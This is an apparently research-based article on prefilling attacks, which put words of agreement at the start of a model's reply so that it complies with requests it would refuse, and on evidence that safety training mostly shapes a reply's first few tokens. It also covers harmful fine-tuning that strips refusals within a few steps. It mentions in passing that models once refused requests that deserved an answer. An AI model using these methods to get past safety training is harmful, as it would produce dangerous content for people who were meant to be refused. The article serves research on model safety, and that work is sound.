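# Prefilling attacks and the token depth of safety alignment

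## What is a prefill, and why does a model continue words it did not choose?

A prefill is text that someone other than the model puts at the start of the model's reply, and that the model then continues. Developers have used prefills for ordinary purposes, such as making a chatbot answer in a fixed data format. But many language models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the reply already begins with words of agreement. Researchers call the deliberate use of such an opening a prefilling attack. The attack takes little skill and does not change the model, so people now use it to study safety training as well as to defeat it. If a few supplied words are enough to change how a model behaves, the training that taught it to refuse may affect only the beginning of each reply.

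### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The program repeats this for each token in the reply.

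Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably respond to a user. Given a bare question, it may continue with an answer or with more quiz questions, depending on the kind of page where such text usually appears.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example replies, human or AI preferences between replies, and outcomes that developers can score. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says the aim of this stage is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and lists reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback among the methods. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that score well. Some researchers describe the effect of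 post-training in terms of personas, which are characters that the model speaks as, each with its own traits, values and manner. The Assistant persona is the default character that post-training teaches the model to speak as.

Post-training teaches models to refuse some requests, and these refusals tend to be formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

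A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Software builds this sequence with a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, reproduce the template of Vicuna, an early open chat model. System instructions come first, then a label for the user, the user's text, and a label for the assistant, called the assistant header. Whatever follows the header counts as the model's reply. An ordinary user controls only the text between the two labels, while a person who prefills also writes the first words of the reply.

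### Generation after a fixed prefix

Let $x$ stand for the input up to and including the assistant header, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ for the reply tokens before it. In ordinary generation a model $M$ produces each token by a random draw:

$$y_t \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

In a prefilled reply someone fixes the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own drawing starts one position later. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as

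$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The number $k$ is the prefill length, which some studies call prefill depth. Both lines use the same function $P_M$, and only the tokens after the bar differ.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives a harmless example. The user asks for Claude's favorite color, and the developer begins the reply with a sentence that disclaims any favorite, then picks green, and breaks off at "because". Claude has to supply the reason. Suppose that Claude, left alone, would pick blue nine times in ten and green once. If Claude wrote the sentence about green in one run and the developer typed the identical sentence in another, the network would receive the same token numbers in the same order both times, so it would compute the same probabilities for the word after "because". The input doesn't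 record who wrote the sentence. Neither do the intermediate results that the model stores from earlier tokens, because they too depend only on the tokens.

The sentence about green is mildly off-policy, meaning that it appears in the model's turn but the model itself would have been unlikely to write it. A model may still have some ability to notice such text, which researchers call prefill awareness, but it would have to infer the insertion from the words alone.

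A model continues a prefilled sentence instead of dropping it largely because of the first stage of its training. Every token that a base model learned to continue came from someone else, such as a journalist, a forum user or a programmer. The example replies in post-training usually come from outside the model too. The model's own earlier words become its usual context only later, in reinforcement learning and everyday use. It has therefore had by far the most practice at continuing other authors' text in a fitting way, and after "it would be green because" the fitting continuation is a reason for green.

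The formula also explains how a prefill can do so much with so little. The probability of a whole reply of $T$ tokens is a product with one factor per token:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A prefill of length $k$ removes the first $k$ factors. In an invented example, a model opens with agreement in 1% of its replies to a harmful request, and 70% of those replies go on to give a harmful answer. Without a prefill, 0.7% of all replies are harmful by this route. When a prefill supplies the agreeing words, the rate is 70%. The model already had this tendency to continue, but it seldshowed because the model rarely opened with agreement. In the remaining 30% of cases the model recovers, meaning that it returns to refusing despite the prefill. Post-training could in principle have lowered the 70% as well as the 1%. When it has worked mainly on the opening, Qi and colleagues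 call this shallow safety alignment.

### How to measure the difference

To see where in a reply post-training has changed a model, researchers compare it with its own base model one position at a time. They feed both models the same request and the same preceding reply tokens, and measure how far the two next-token distributions differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary it is

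$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

with $P$ from the post-trained model and $Q$ from the base model in the comparison that Qi and colleagues make. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the post-trained model favors tokens that the base model finds unlikely. Computed at each position in a reply, it gives the per-token KL divergence.

An invented case with only two possible tokens at each position makes the arithmetic visible.

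| Position in the reply | Post-trained model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sorry" 0.90, "Sure" 0.10 | "Sorry" 0.20, "Sure" 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 2, after "Sure" | "here" 0.75, "but" 0.25 | "here" 0.80, "but" 0.20 | 0.007 |

At the first position the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.80), or 1.354 − 0.208, which is about 1.15. At the second it is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.80) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20), or about 0.007. The two models' predictions are very different for the first token and nearly the same for the token after "Sure". The sum also depends on the order of the models, and with the base model in place of $P$ it would be 1.36 at the first position.

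KL divergence compares probabilities, so computing it doesn't require judging whether a reply is harmful. The other two common measures describe the model's behavior. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that end in a reply judged harmful. Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests under attack and call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Researchers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as the two that Llama-2 favored.

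The refusal rate is not always 100% minus the attack success rate, because many replies don't fit neatly into either category. Vega and colleagues describe one reply that surrounded the requested program with warnings, and another that began to answer but declined before giving anything useful. A phrase search could count both as refusals, but the researchers, labeling by hand, marked the first as harmful and the second as safe.

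Automatic judges have trouble with the same cases. Vega and colleagues scored one set of attacked replies both by hand and with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate was 66.19% by Llama Guard's labels and 90.89% by the hand labels. Nearly 31% of all the replies were labelled harmful by hand but safe by Llama Guard, which Vega and colleagues attribute to an over-reliance on apologetic phrases. One author did all the hand labelling, so the higher figure is also open to dispute.

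The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Struppek and colleagues make five versions of each kind of prefill and count a kind as successful on a request if any of the five works. For a fair baseline, they send each request to the model 115 times without a prefill. With 115 tries per request, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who judged the replies and how many tries the attacker had, and rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

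### Who can prefill

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer can prefill it, because that computer assembles the input, including whatever follows the assistant header. With a hosted model, the company that runs the interface decides whether users can prefill. Vega and colleagues point out that a service can block the attack by applying the chat template on its own servers and letting users fill only the user's slot. This works equally well when the hosted model is open-weight.

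In December 2023, a paper by Vega and colleagues gave the technique an early name, "priming attacks". Earlier attacks on open models had used an automated search to find odd strings of characters that, when added to a request, pushed the model to begin by agreeing. The search could take one to two hours per request. Vega and colleagues saw that with open weights, an attacker could write the agreeing sentence directly. They had a base model, Llama-2 7B, write the openings from 15 examples, at about a second each. Each opening agreed to the request and then broke off partway through the first sentence of the answer. They reasoned that a model in the middle of a compliant sentence would have trouble switching to a refusal. They tested these openings on 485 harmful requests and compared them with a plain sentence of agreement.

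By hand count, the 7B chat version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies 0.41% of the time with no prefill, 35.32% after the plain agreement and 90.89% after the longer opening. The 13B version was somewhat more resistant, with rates of 0%, 22.89% and 51.13% as judged by Llama Guard. Vicuna, also judged by Llama Guard, had already reached about 85% after the plain agreement, and the extra words added almost nothing. The paper tentatively attributes part of such gaps to differences in safety training. The Llama-2 results were an early sign that a few more tokens of prefill can make a large difference, although the longer openings differed from the plain ones in content as well as length.

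Vega and colleagues caution that some of the "successful" replies gave only very general, or possibly even wrong, information, and that getting a high-quality harmful reply looked much harder than getting a harmful reply at all. Their success rates measure whether the model complied with the request, and they left the usefulness of the answers to later work. The vulnerability was still present in 2026, when Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful replies from every model.

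### Prefilling as a product feature

Prefilling also has uses outside of attacks, and Anthropic offered it to customers as a convenience. An early version of its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response* said that a prefill could improve steering, control the output format, and help Claude stay in character during role-play. The later version that contains the favorite-color example recommends very short prefills for formatting and role-play. A single opening curly brace makes Claude skip its introductory remarks and go straight to JSON, a text format for structured data. A character's name in square brackets reminds Claude to keep playing that character, even over a long conversation.

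Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that attackers could exploit this interface just as they exploit open weights. Anthropic nonetheless extended the feature for a time. From 15 January 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, developers could also prefill replies in requests that use tools. According to a later copy of Anthropic's documentation page, prefilling works only without extended thinking, the mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

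Anthropic began withdrawing support for prefilled replies on 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 without it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, also lack it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, Anthropic warned developers that a prefill that worked on Haiku 4.5 could now produce an error. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, from the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onward, the server rejects any request whose last message is a partly written reply for Claude to continue.

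Anthropic's stated reason is that the models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are unnecessary. The guide offers a substitute for each old use. Developers who wanted JSON can use a feature that holds the reply to a given structure. Those who wanted to resume an interrupted reply can quote its last words in the user's message and ask Claude to continue, which moves the text out of the model's turn. For developers who used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, Anthropic says Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should, so a clear request is enough.

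The explanation doesn't mention attacks, but the entry on refusals describes the same mechanism as a prefilling attack, applied to requests that deserved an answer. The new rule blocks both uses. We can only guess whether safety influenced the decision. Developers can still insert messages in the assistant's name earlier in a conversation.

Claude models older than the 4.6 generation still accept prefills, but their number is shrinking. Anthropic has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026. Outside researchers can no longer use the public interface to vary the length of a prefill on the newest Claude models and see where the model's behavior changes, so such experiments are mostly limited to open-weight models.

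## How much does post-training change the first tokens compared with later ones?

Some developers of open-weight models publish both the base model and the chat model made from it, so researchers can look for shallow safety alignment directly by comparing the two at each token position. In models from 2023 and 2024, the differences were largest at the start of the reply. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found the same pattern after training in mathematical reasoning, along with a few later tokens that matter a great deal.

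### How the base model ranks the assistant's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model, Llama-2-7B, on a mixed set of 1,000 requests. They generated a reply to each request by taking the chat model's most probable token at every step. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and preceding reply tokens, then checked where the chat model's next token ranked by probability in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

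On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The chat model wrote something the base model would rarely have produced at only about 8 positions in 100. Lin and colleagues repeated the count for Vicuna, which was built from Llama-2, and for Mistral-7B and its instruction-following version. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in this way for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their Llama-2 average. Llama-2-Chat had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the other two had only had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies token by token.

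The shifted tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot", "Thank" and the beginnings of apologies. Factual content sat mostly at unshifted positions. In one reply, the base model also predicted the answer, "Chihuahua", and the dog's weight and length. The base model could also write the answer by itself once the text began "Thank you for asking! The". This harmless prefill works in the opposite direction from an attack, because a few words in the assistant's style made a base model answer like an assistant.

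The average KL divergence between the two models also fell later in the reply, and the probability that the base model gave to the chat model's token rose to nearly 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token had an average rank better than 5 among the base model's predictions. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of another 2023 paper, which holds that post-training mainly teaches a format for talking to users while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They tested the hypothesis by giving base models a system prompt and three fixed example exchanges, with no further training. On their own benchmark, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat.

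Rank is a coarse measure, though. In a hypothetical case with two possible tokens, the base model gives the top one a probability of 0.55 and the chat model gives it 0.99. The method counts the position as unshifted, although the KL divergence is about 0.54 and the base model would have picked the other token almost half the time. Also, by the fiftieth token, the base model's context contains 49 tokens of tidy assistant prose, which are strong evidence of what sort of document it is continuing. Its agreement there doesn't mean that it would have written such a reply from the start.

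*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the same ranking to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and their chat versions, with 200 questions each from a maths test, a general-knowledge test and a set of open-ended instructions. The base model's uncertainty largely predicted which positions shifted. For Llama-2-70B on maths problems, the two models' top choices differed more than 90% of the time wherever the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1. A cutoff of 0.5 on that probability caught over 80% of the shifted positions and flagged only 11% of all positions.

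Fei and colleagues then used this to build a text generation method. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token drops below a cutoff, a small chat model supplies the next word, and the base model continues from there. The small model contributes about 10% of the tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70B scored 33.8% alone, the 7B chat model scored 42.5%, and the two together scored 57.9%, slightly more than the 56.7% of Llama-2-70B-Chat. With Gemma-2, the combination scored 70.3%, against 74.4% for the large chat model. GPT-4o also judged the combined models about as safe as the chat models on the open-ended instructions.

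This is stronger evidence than a count of ranks, because it shows that a tenth of the tokens can account for most of the post-training effect that such benchmarks detect. Some of those tokens come later in the response. In the worked example, a subtraction problem about a school basketball team, the small model opens with "Sure, I'd" and later adds "So, let's". Those later words lead the base model to work through the problem in steps and get the right answer, whereas on its own it stated a wrong number. For ordinary helpfulness, post-training therefore acts on more than the first few tokens.

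### Refusals and harmful answers

The case that post-training changes only the opening is stronger for refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to start with the same two phrases, and Gemma-7B-IT, the chat version of a small open model from Google, shows a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues found that it began 96.7% of its replies to the same harmful instructions with "I am unable".

Such uniform openings make a shortcut possible. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the rest of the answer certain to follow if that token appears. The model would pass any ordinary safety test even though training had changed its behavior at only one position.

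"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" prefilled base models with a refusal opening to test whether that is enough to prevent harmful replies. The table gives the share of 330 harmful instructions that led to a harmful reply.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
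| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any prefill, the chat versions had rates of 0% for Llama-2 and 2.1% for Gemma, so a few prefilled words brought the base models almost to the same level. Qi and colleagues point out that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and that a base model will have learned this from ordinary writing. The longer apology worked much better than "I apologize" alone, which can still be followed by an answer.

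The measure makes the base models look somewhat better than they are. A GPT-4 judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only replies with a 5 counted as harmful. A base model that apologized and then produced nonsense would therefore do as well as one that explained its refusal clearly. The low rates show that harmful content mostly disappeared, but not that the base models refused well.

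The prefix test shows that the shortcut exists. To check whether post-training takes it, Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence of chat models from their base models. They generated a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused, then fed these answers to Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model, and to the two Gemma models. In both families, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once the text was several tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. This is the central evidence for shallow safety alignment, and it fits the same paper's prefilling attacks, in which the success rate climbed from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part of the harmful answer grew.

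Part of the drop may occur because a text constrains its next word more as it gets longer, so the predictions of any two related models tend to converge. Lin and colleagues also saw a falling curve on general requests, where safety was mostly not at issue. But this can't explain all of the drop. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to recover from harmful openings, the divergence on the later tokens of the same harmful answers rose to a much higher level. Post-training could therefore have changed those later predictions more than it originally did.

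### What fine-tuning undoes first

If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, further training should be able to undo it quickly by changing how the model generates those tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers and tracking what happened at each token position.

Fine-tuning reduces a loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token. In a hypothetical example, if a chat model gives a compliant first word a probability of 1% and a later word 60%, the loss is about 4.6 for the first word and 0.5 for the later one. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of the change to the model's weights, tends to be larger where the loss is larger. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first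 few positions than at later ones. After a few steps of training, the model's predictions had also changed most at those early positions.

Refusals declined just as fast. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At 64 examples per step, six steps are fewer than four passes through the 100 examples.

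Fine-tuning on harmless data did some of the same damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on writing database queries and, separately, on summarizing dialogues. After ten steps, the rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the database queries and to 22.1% with the summaries. More than 600 steps later, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. They hypothesize that the chat model gave very high probability to certain friendly openings, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large corrections at the first positions, which may disrupt the refusal openings as a side effect. The early rise in harmful replies is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

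The most direct test was to protect the opening and see whether safety survived. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the model could learn freely at later positions but could move only a little at the first five. Write $P_\theta$ for the model in training and $P_0$ for the original chat model. The new objective is to minimize, on average over the training examples,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

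where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the objective holds position $t$. With a very small $\beta_t$, this is practically ordinary fine-tuning. With a large one, the model stops gaining anything from a token once that token is more probable than it was originally.

The objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at each position by $2/(1+r^{\beta_t})$, where $r$ is the target token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. At the start of training $r$ is 1, so the factor is 1 and the gradient is unchanged. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the factor is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that, so learning nearly stops at the second to fifth tokens but continues almost as usual after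 them.

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 88.9% of requests under the ordinary objective and 4.6% under the constrained one. For Gemma the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint also worked against a data set that trained the model to think of itself as an absolutely obedient agent, reducing Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 79.5% to 8.1%. It mostly preserved useful learning, lowering Llama-2's score from 99.1% to 98.5% on database queries, though from 41.7% to 37.4% on maths word problems.

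With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the rate of harmful replies stayed at 86.2%. The strong setting of 2 at every position reduced it to 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn the maths task and scored 2.1%, down from 25.5% before any fine-tuning. So constraining the opening provides most of the safety, while a strong constraint everywhere greatly reduces the model's ability.

The 4.6% attack success rate also depends on a warm-up, in which Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without it, the constrained objective left the attack success rate at 29.1%. The warm-up did not help ordinary fine-tuning, which still ended at 89.4%. The constrained objective probably needs it because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change, and a few full-sized steps are enough to destroy the model's refusals.

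These safety tests used plain requests with no prefill. The low rates mean that the refusal openings survived the fine-tuning, and the method leaves the later tokens as they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where these models' refusal behavior is located, but the method does not make their safety any deeper.

### Newer models and reinforcement learning

All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the refusal experiments used only 7B models. In 2026, Struppek and colleagues ran prefilling attacks on 50 open-weight models, and their results suggest that the weakness has lasted, but attack success rates can't show at which positions the models differ from their base versions. Newer token-by-token comparisons mostly concern training in mathematical and other reasoning, and mainly compare the effects of supervised fine-tuning with those of reinforcement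 learning.

Most of these studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the answers that did better than the group's average. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions from a larger model. In GRPO, its answers were only checked against the correct ones. The supervised models ended up with a much larger KL divergence from the base model, on both maths and unrelated tasks. Their token ranks shifted at many positions throughout the reply, while the GRPO model's ranks shifted much less, often at words like "But" and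 "So" that steer an argument. The wide shifts hurt instruction following: the base model scored 69.2% on a test of it, the GRPO model 70.0% and the better of the supervised models 42.3%.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to models they had trained on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. The table shows their figures alongside those from 2023.

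| Training | Reference model's first choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, full post-training (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The gap between the last two rows is large, but the training setups weren't matched. The supervised models trained for about 1,500 steps. The GRPO models trained for 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate, and their objective included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues also started from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models that had already gone through post-training, so their figures, including the 0.2%, measure the effect of a further round of training, not the full change from a base model to an assistant.

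*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, avoids some of these problems. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' own solutions to competition maths problems. It measures the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives the same value whichever model comes first. This measure never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. One trained model had near-zero divergence from the base at more than 98% of positions. The other, which was trained without a penalty for moving away from the base model, did at more than 83%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced much broader changes.

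Averaged over many solutions, the divergence was highest near the beginning, lower through the middle, and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Supervised fine-tuning raised the divergence throughout the reply, but the peak was still near the start. So the early concentration is not limited to refusals or to models from 2023. In the refusal studies, however, little divergence seemed to remain after the opening.

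How much reinforcement learning changes a model also depends on the training objective. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares several objectives by the share of positions at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model exceeds 0.1. GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while RLRT, another reinforcement learning objective, exceeded the threshold at far more of them. It is reasonable to guess that reinforcement learning on harmful requests also changes little at most positions, but none of these four studies tested this or measured refusals.

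### What an average over positions can hide

Post-training can make important changes in the later part of a reply even when the average change there is near zero. The Qwen Pilot Team tested this by having the base model write solutions while replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's. The base model's accuracy climbed toward the trained model's as they replaced more tokens. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base level. Nearly all of the benefit of training therefore came from a few positions. At most of these, training had only shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

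Decisive positions later in a reply can disappear when divergence is averaged across replies. Suppose every reply has 200 tokens and one decisive position with a divergence of 2, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the reply. Averaged over many replies, it adds only 0.01 at each position. The model usually settles whether to refuse or agree in the opening tokens, which line up across replies, so that decision appears as a tall peak in the average. *Sparse but Critical* reports this kind of masking, with individual solutions showing sharp spikes at scattered positions that averaging smoothed away.

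The flat tail of the KL curve could hide a few positions where a chat model would reliably turn back from a harmful answer, in which case its safety alignment would be deeper than the curve suggests. The prefilling results make this unlikely for Llama-2-7B-Chat, since more than half of its continuations were harmful after 10 prefilled tokens, but it may be true of models that resist longer prefills.

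The curve also depends on the text used to compare the two models. Lin and colleagues scored the chat model's own replies, while Qi and colleagues scored harmful answers that neither of their models had written. Divergence fell with position in both cases, but probably for different reasons. Once a chat model has opened with a refusal, the base model also continues the refusal, as the prefix test showed, so their predictions differ little. After the opening of a harmful answer, the chat model continues the answer much as the base model would. Only the second case is a safety problem, but a low divergence at token 20 could come from either.

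Harmful answers are the right text to score for studying prefilling, because the attack makes the model continue from the start of one. But these answers are off-policy for the chat model from the first word, and they all came from the altered GPT-3.5-Turbo. Answers in another style, or written by Llama-2 itself after its refusals were removed, might give the chat model more or fewer places to switch to a refusal, and so produce a different curve for the same pair of models.

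## Why does training act mostly on the first tokens?

Shallow safety alignment is a side effect of how developers usually train models to refuse. Ordinary post-training seldom has a model continue from partway through a harmful answer, so the model gets little correction there. Several researchers have tried to formalize this explanation, but they disagree about which part of training is responsible and whether the result is a fault.

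### Which positions the training reaches

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example replies written by people or other models. For a harmful request, the example is a refusal from start to finish. Qi and colleagues point out that it would be unnatural for a person to write the start of a harmful answer and then refuse. The model therefore gets many examples of how to begin and continue a refusal, but none of how to refuse after starting a harmful answer.

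The proof in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) treats the alignment gradient as zero at any input outside the alignment data. This assumption is too strong, because a model uses the same weights for every input, so training on one request changes its replies to others. Otherwise, a model could refuse only the requests it had seen in training. Missing examples make a correction at later positions weaker and less predictable, but still possible.

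Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap, because the model writes its own replies and a harmful one gets a low score. But the model has to write the harmful opening first. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability has two factors:

$$P_M(h \mid x) = \underbrace{P_M(h_1 \mid x)}_{p} \times \underbrace{P_M(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)}_{q}.$$

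Suppose that $p$ is 0.001 and $q$, counting every harmful way to finish the answer, is 0.98. The product is 0.00098, so a test with 1,000 harmful requests would produce about one harmful reply. Prefilling the first token raises the rate to 98%.

The same small $p$ limits what reinforcement learning can correct. If the model writes 10,000 replies to harmful requests, only about 10 reach the second token of a harmful answer and show what the model does there. If $p$ falls to one in a million, developers would need about a million replies to see a single case.

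Counting samples doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. The pressure on the first token also fades as harmful replies become rare, so something must make the first token change more before that happens. A simplified model with one adjustable setting for each factor, its log-odds, shows what. Training to reduce $pq$ pushes on the two settings in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,q \quad \text{for the first token}, \qquad p\,q(1-q) \quad \text{for the rest}.$$

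Suppose a toy model has one setting for the probability $p$ that it starts a harmful answer, and another for the probability $q$ that it finishes one it has started. Training then pushes on the first token $(1-p)/(1-q)$ times as strongly as on the rest of the answer. If $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.98$ before training, the push on the first token is 15 times as strong, and by the time gradient descent has cut $p$ to 0.001, $q$ has only fallen to about 0.975. If $q$ starts at 0.90 instead, the ratio is 3 and $q$ ends up near 0.51. The shallow result therefore depends on the base model being almost certain to finish a harmful answer once it has started one. A real model doesn't have separate settings for each position, but the example shows how much the sampling argument depends on this condition.

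### Near-certain tokens and the size of the gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base their theory on "autoregressive consistency", a base model's tendency to give high probability to whatever continues the reply so far, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer. Training has little to change when a token's probability is already close to 1. They prove that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that limits how strongly the weights affect the network's raw outputs. With a small enough learning rate, the later predictions then stay close to the base model's throughout training.

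Lyu and colleagues' own measurements don't meet the condition. Using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, they recorded the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound is $0.14C$, but with $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is $C$, which is no restriction. Lyu and colleagues say that the data support only a "soft" version of the assumption, and add that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. This is a fair defence of the idea, since much of what remains to be learned at such a position is wording, but the theorem still doesn't constrain models this uncertain.

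The theory also covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of finished replies to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. When the pair is a refusal and a harmful answer, the model processes every token of the harmful answer. But Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, note that objectives of this kind specify good behavior only through the difference between the two replies, without specifying how the probability of each should change.

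A change to the first tokens can supply most of that difference. Suppose training lowers the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 0.7 to 0.0007 and raises that of the refusal's first token from 0.2 to 0.98. The log-probability gap between the replies grows by $\ln 1000 + \ln 4.9$, or about 8.5. DPO multiplies the gradient at every position by a common factor that shrinks as this gap grows. With DPO's scaling parameter set to 1, the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.0002, and learning practically stops at all positions. Given its first token, the rest of the harmful answer is still as likely as before. A smaller scaling parameter would keep training going for longer.

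Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, propose a more general cause. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency, while the signal for later tokens decays as it passes through longer contexts. They define the gradient's size at each position but plot only KL divergence and token counts as evidence. The argument is also doubtful because, in a transformer, the loss at each position passes back through the same number of layers. When Qi and colleagues measured gradients during harmful fine-tuning, the large early ones occurred where the loss was large. Their training on recovery examples also changed the later positions, which would be hard to explain if the signal always decayed there.

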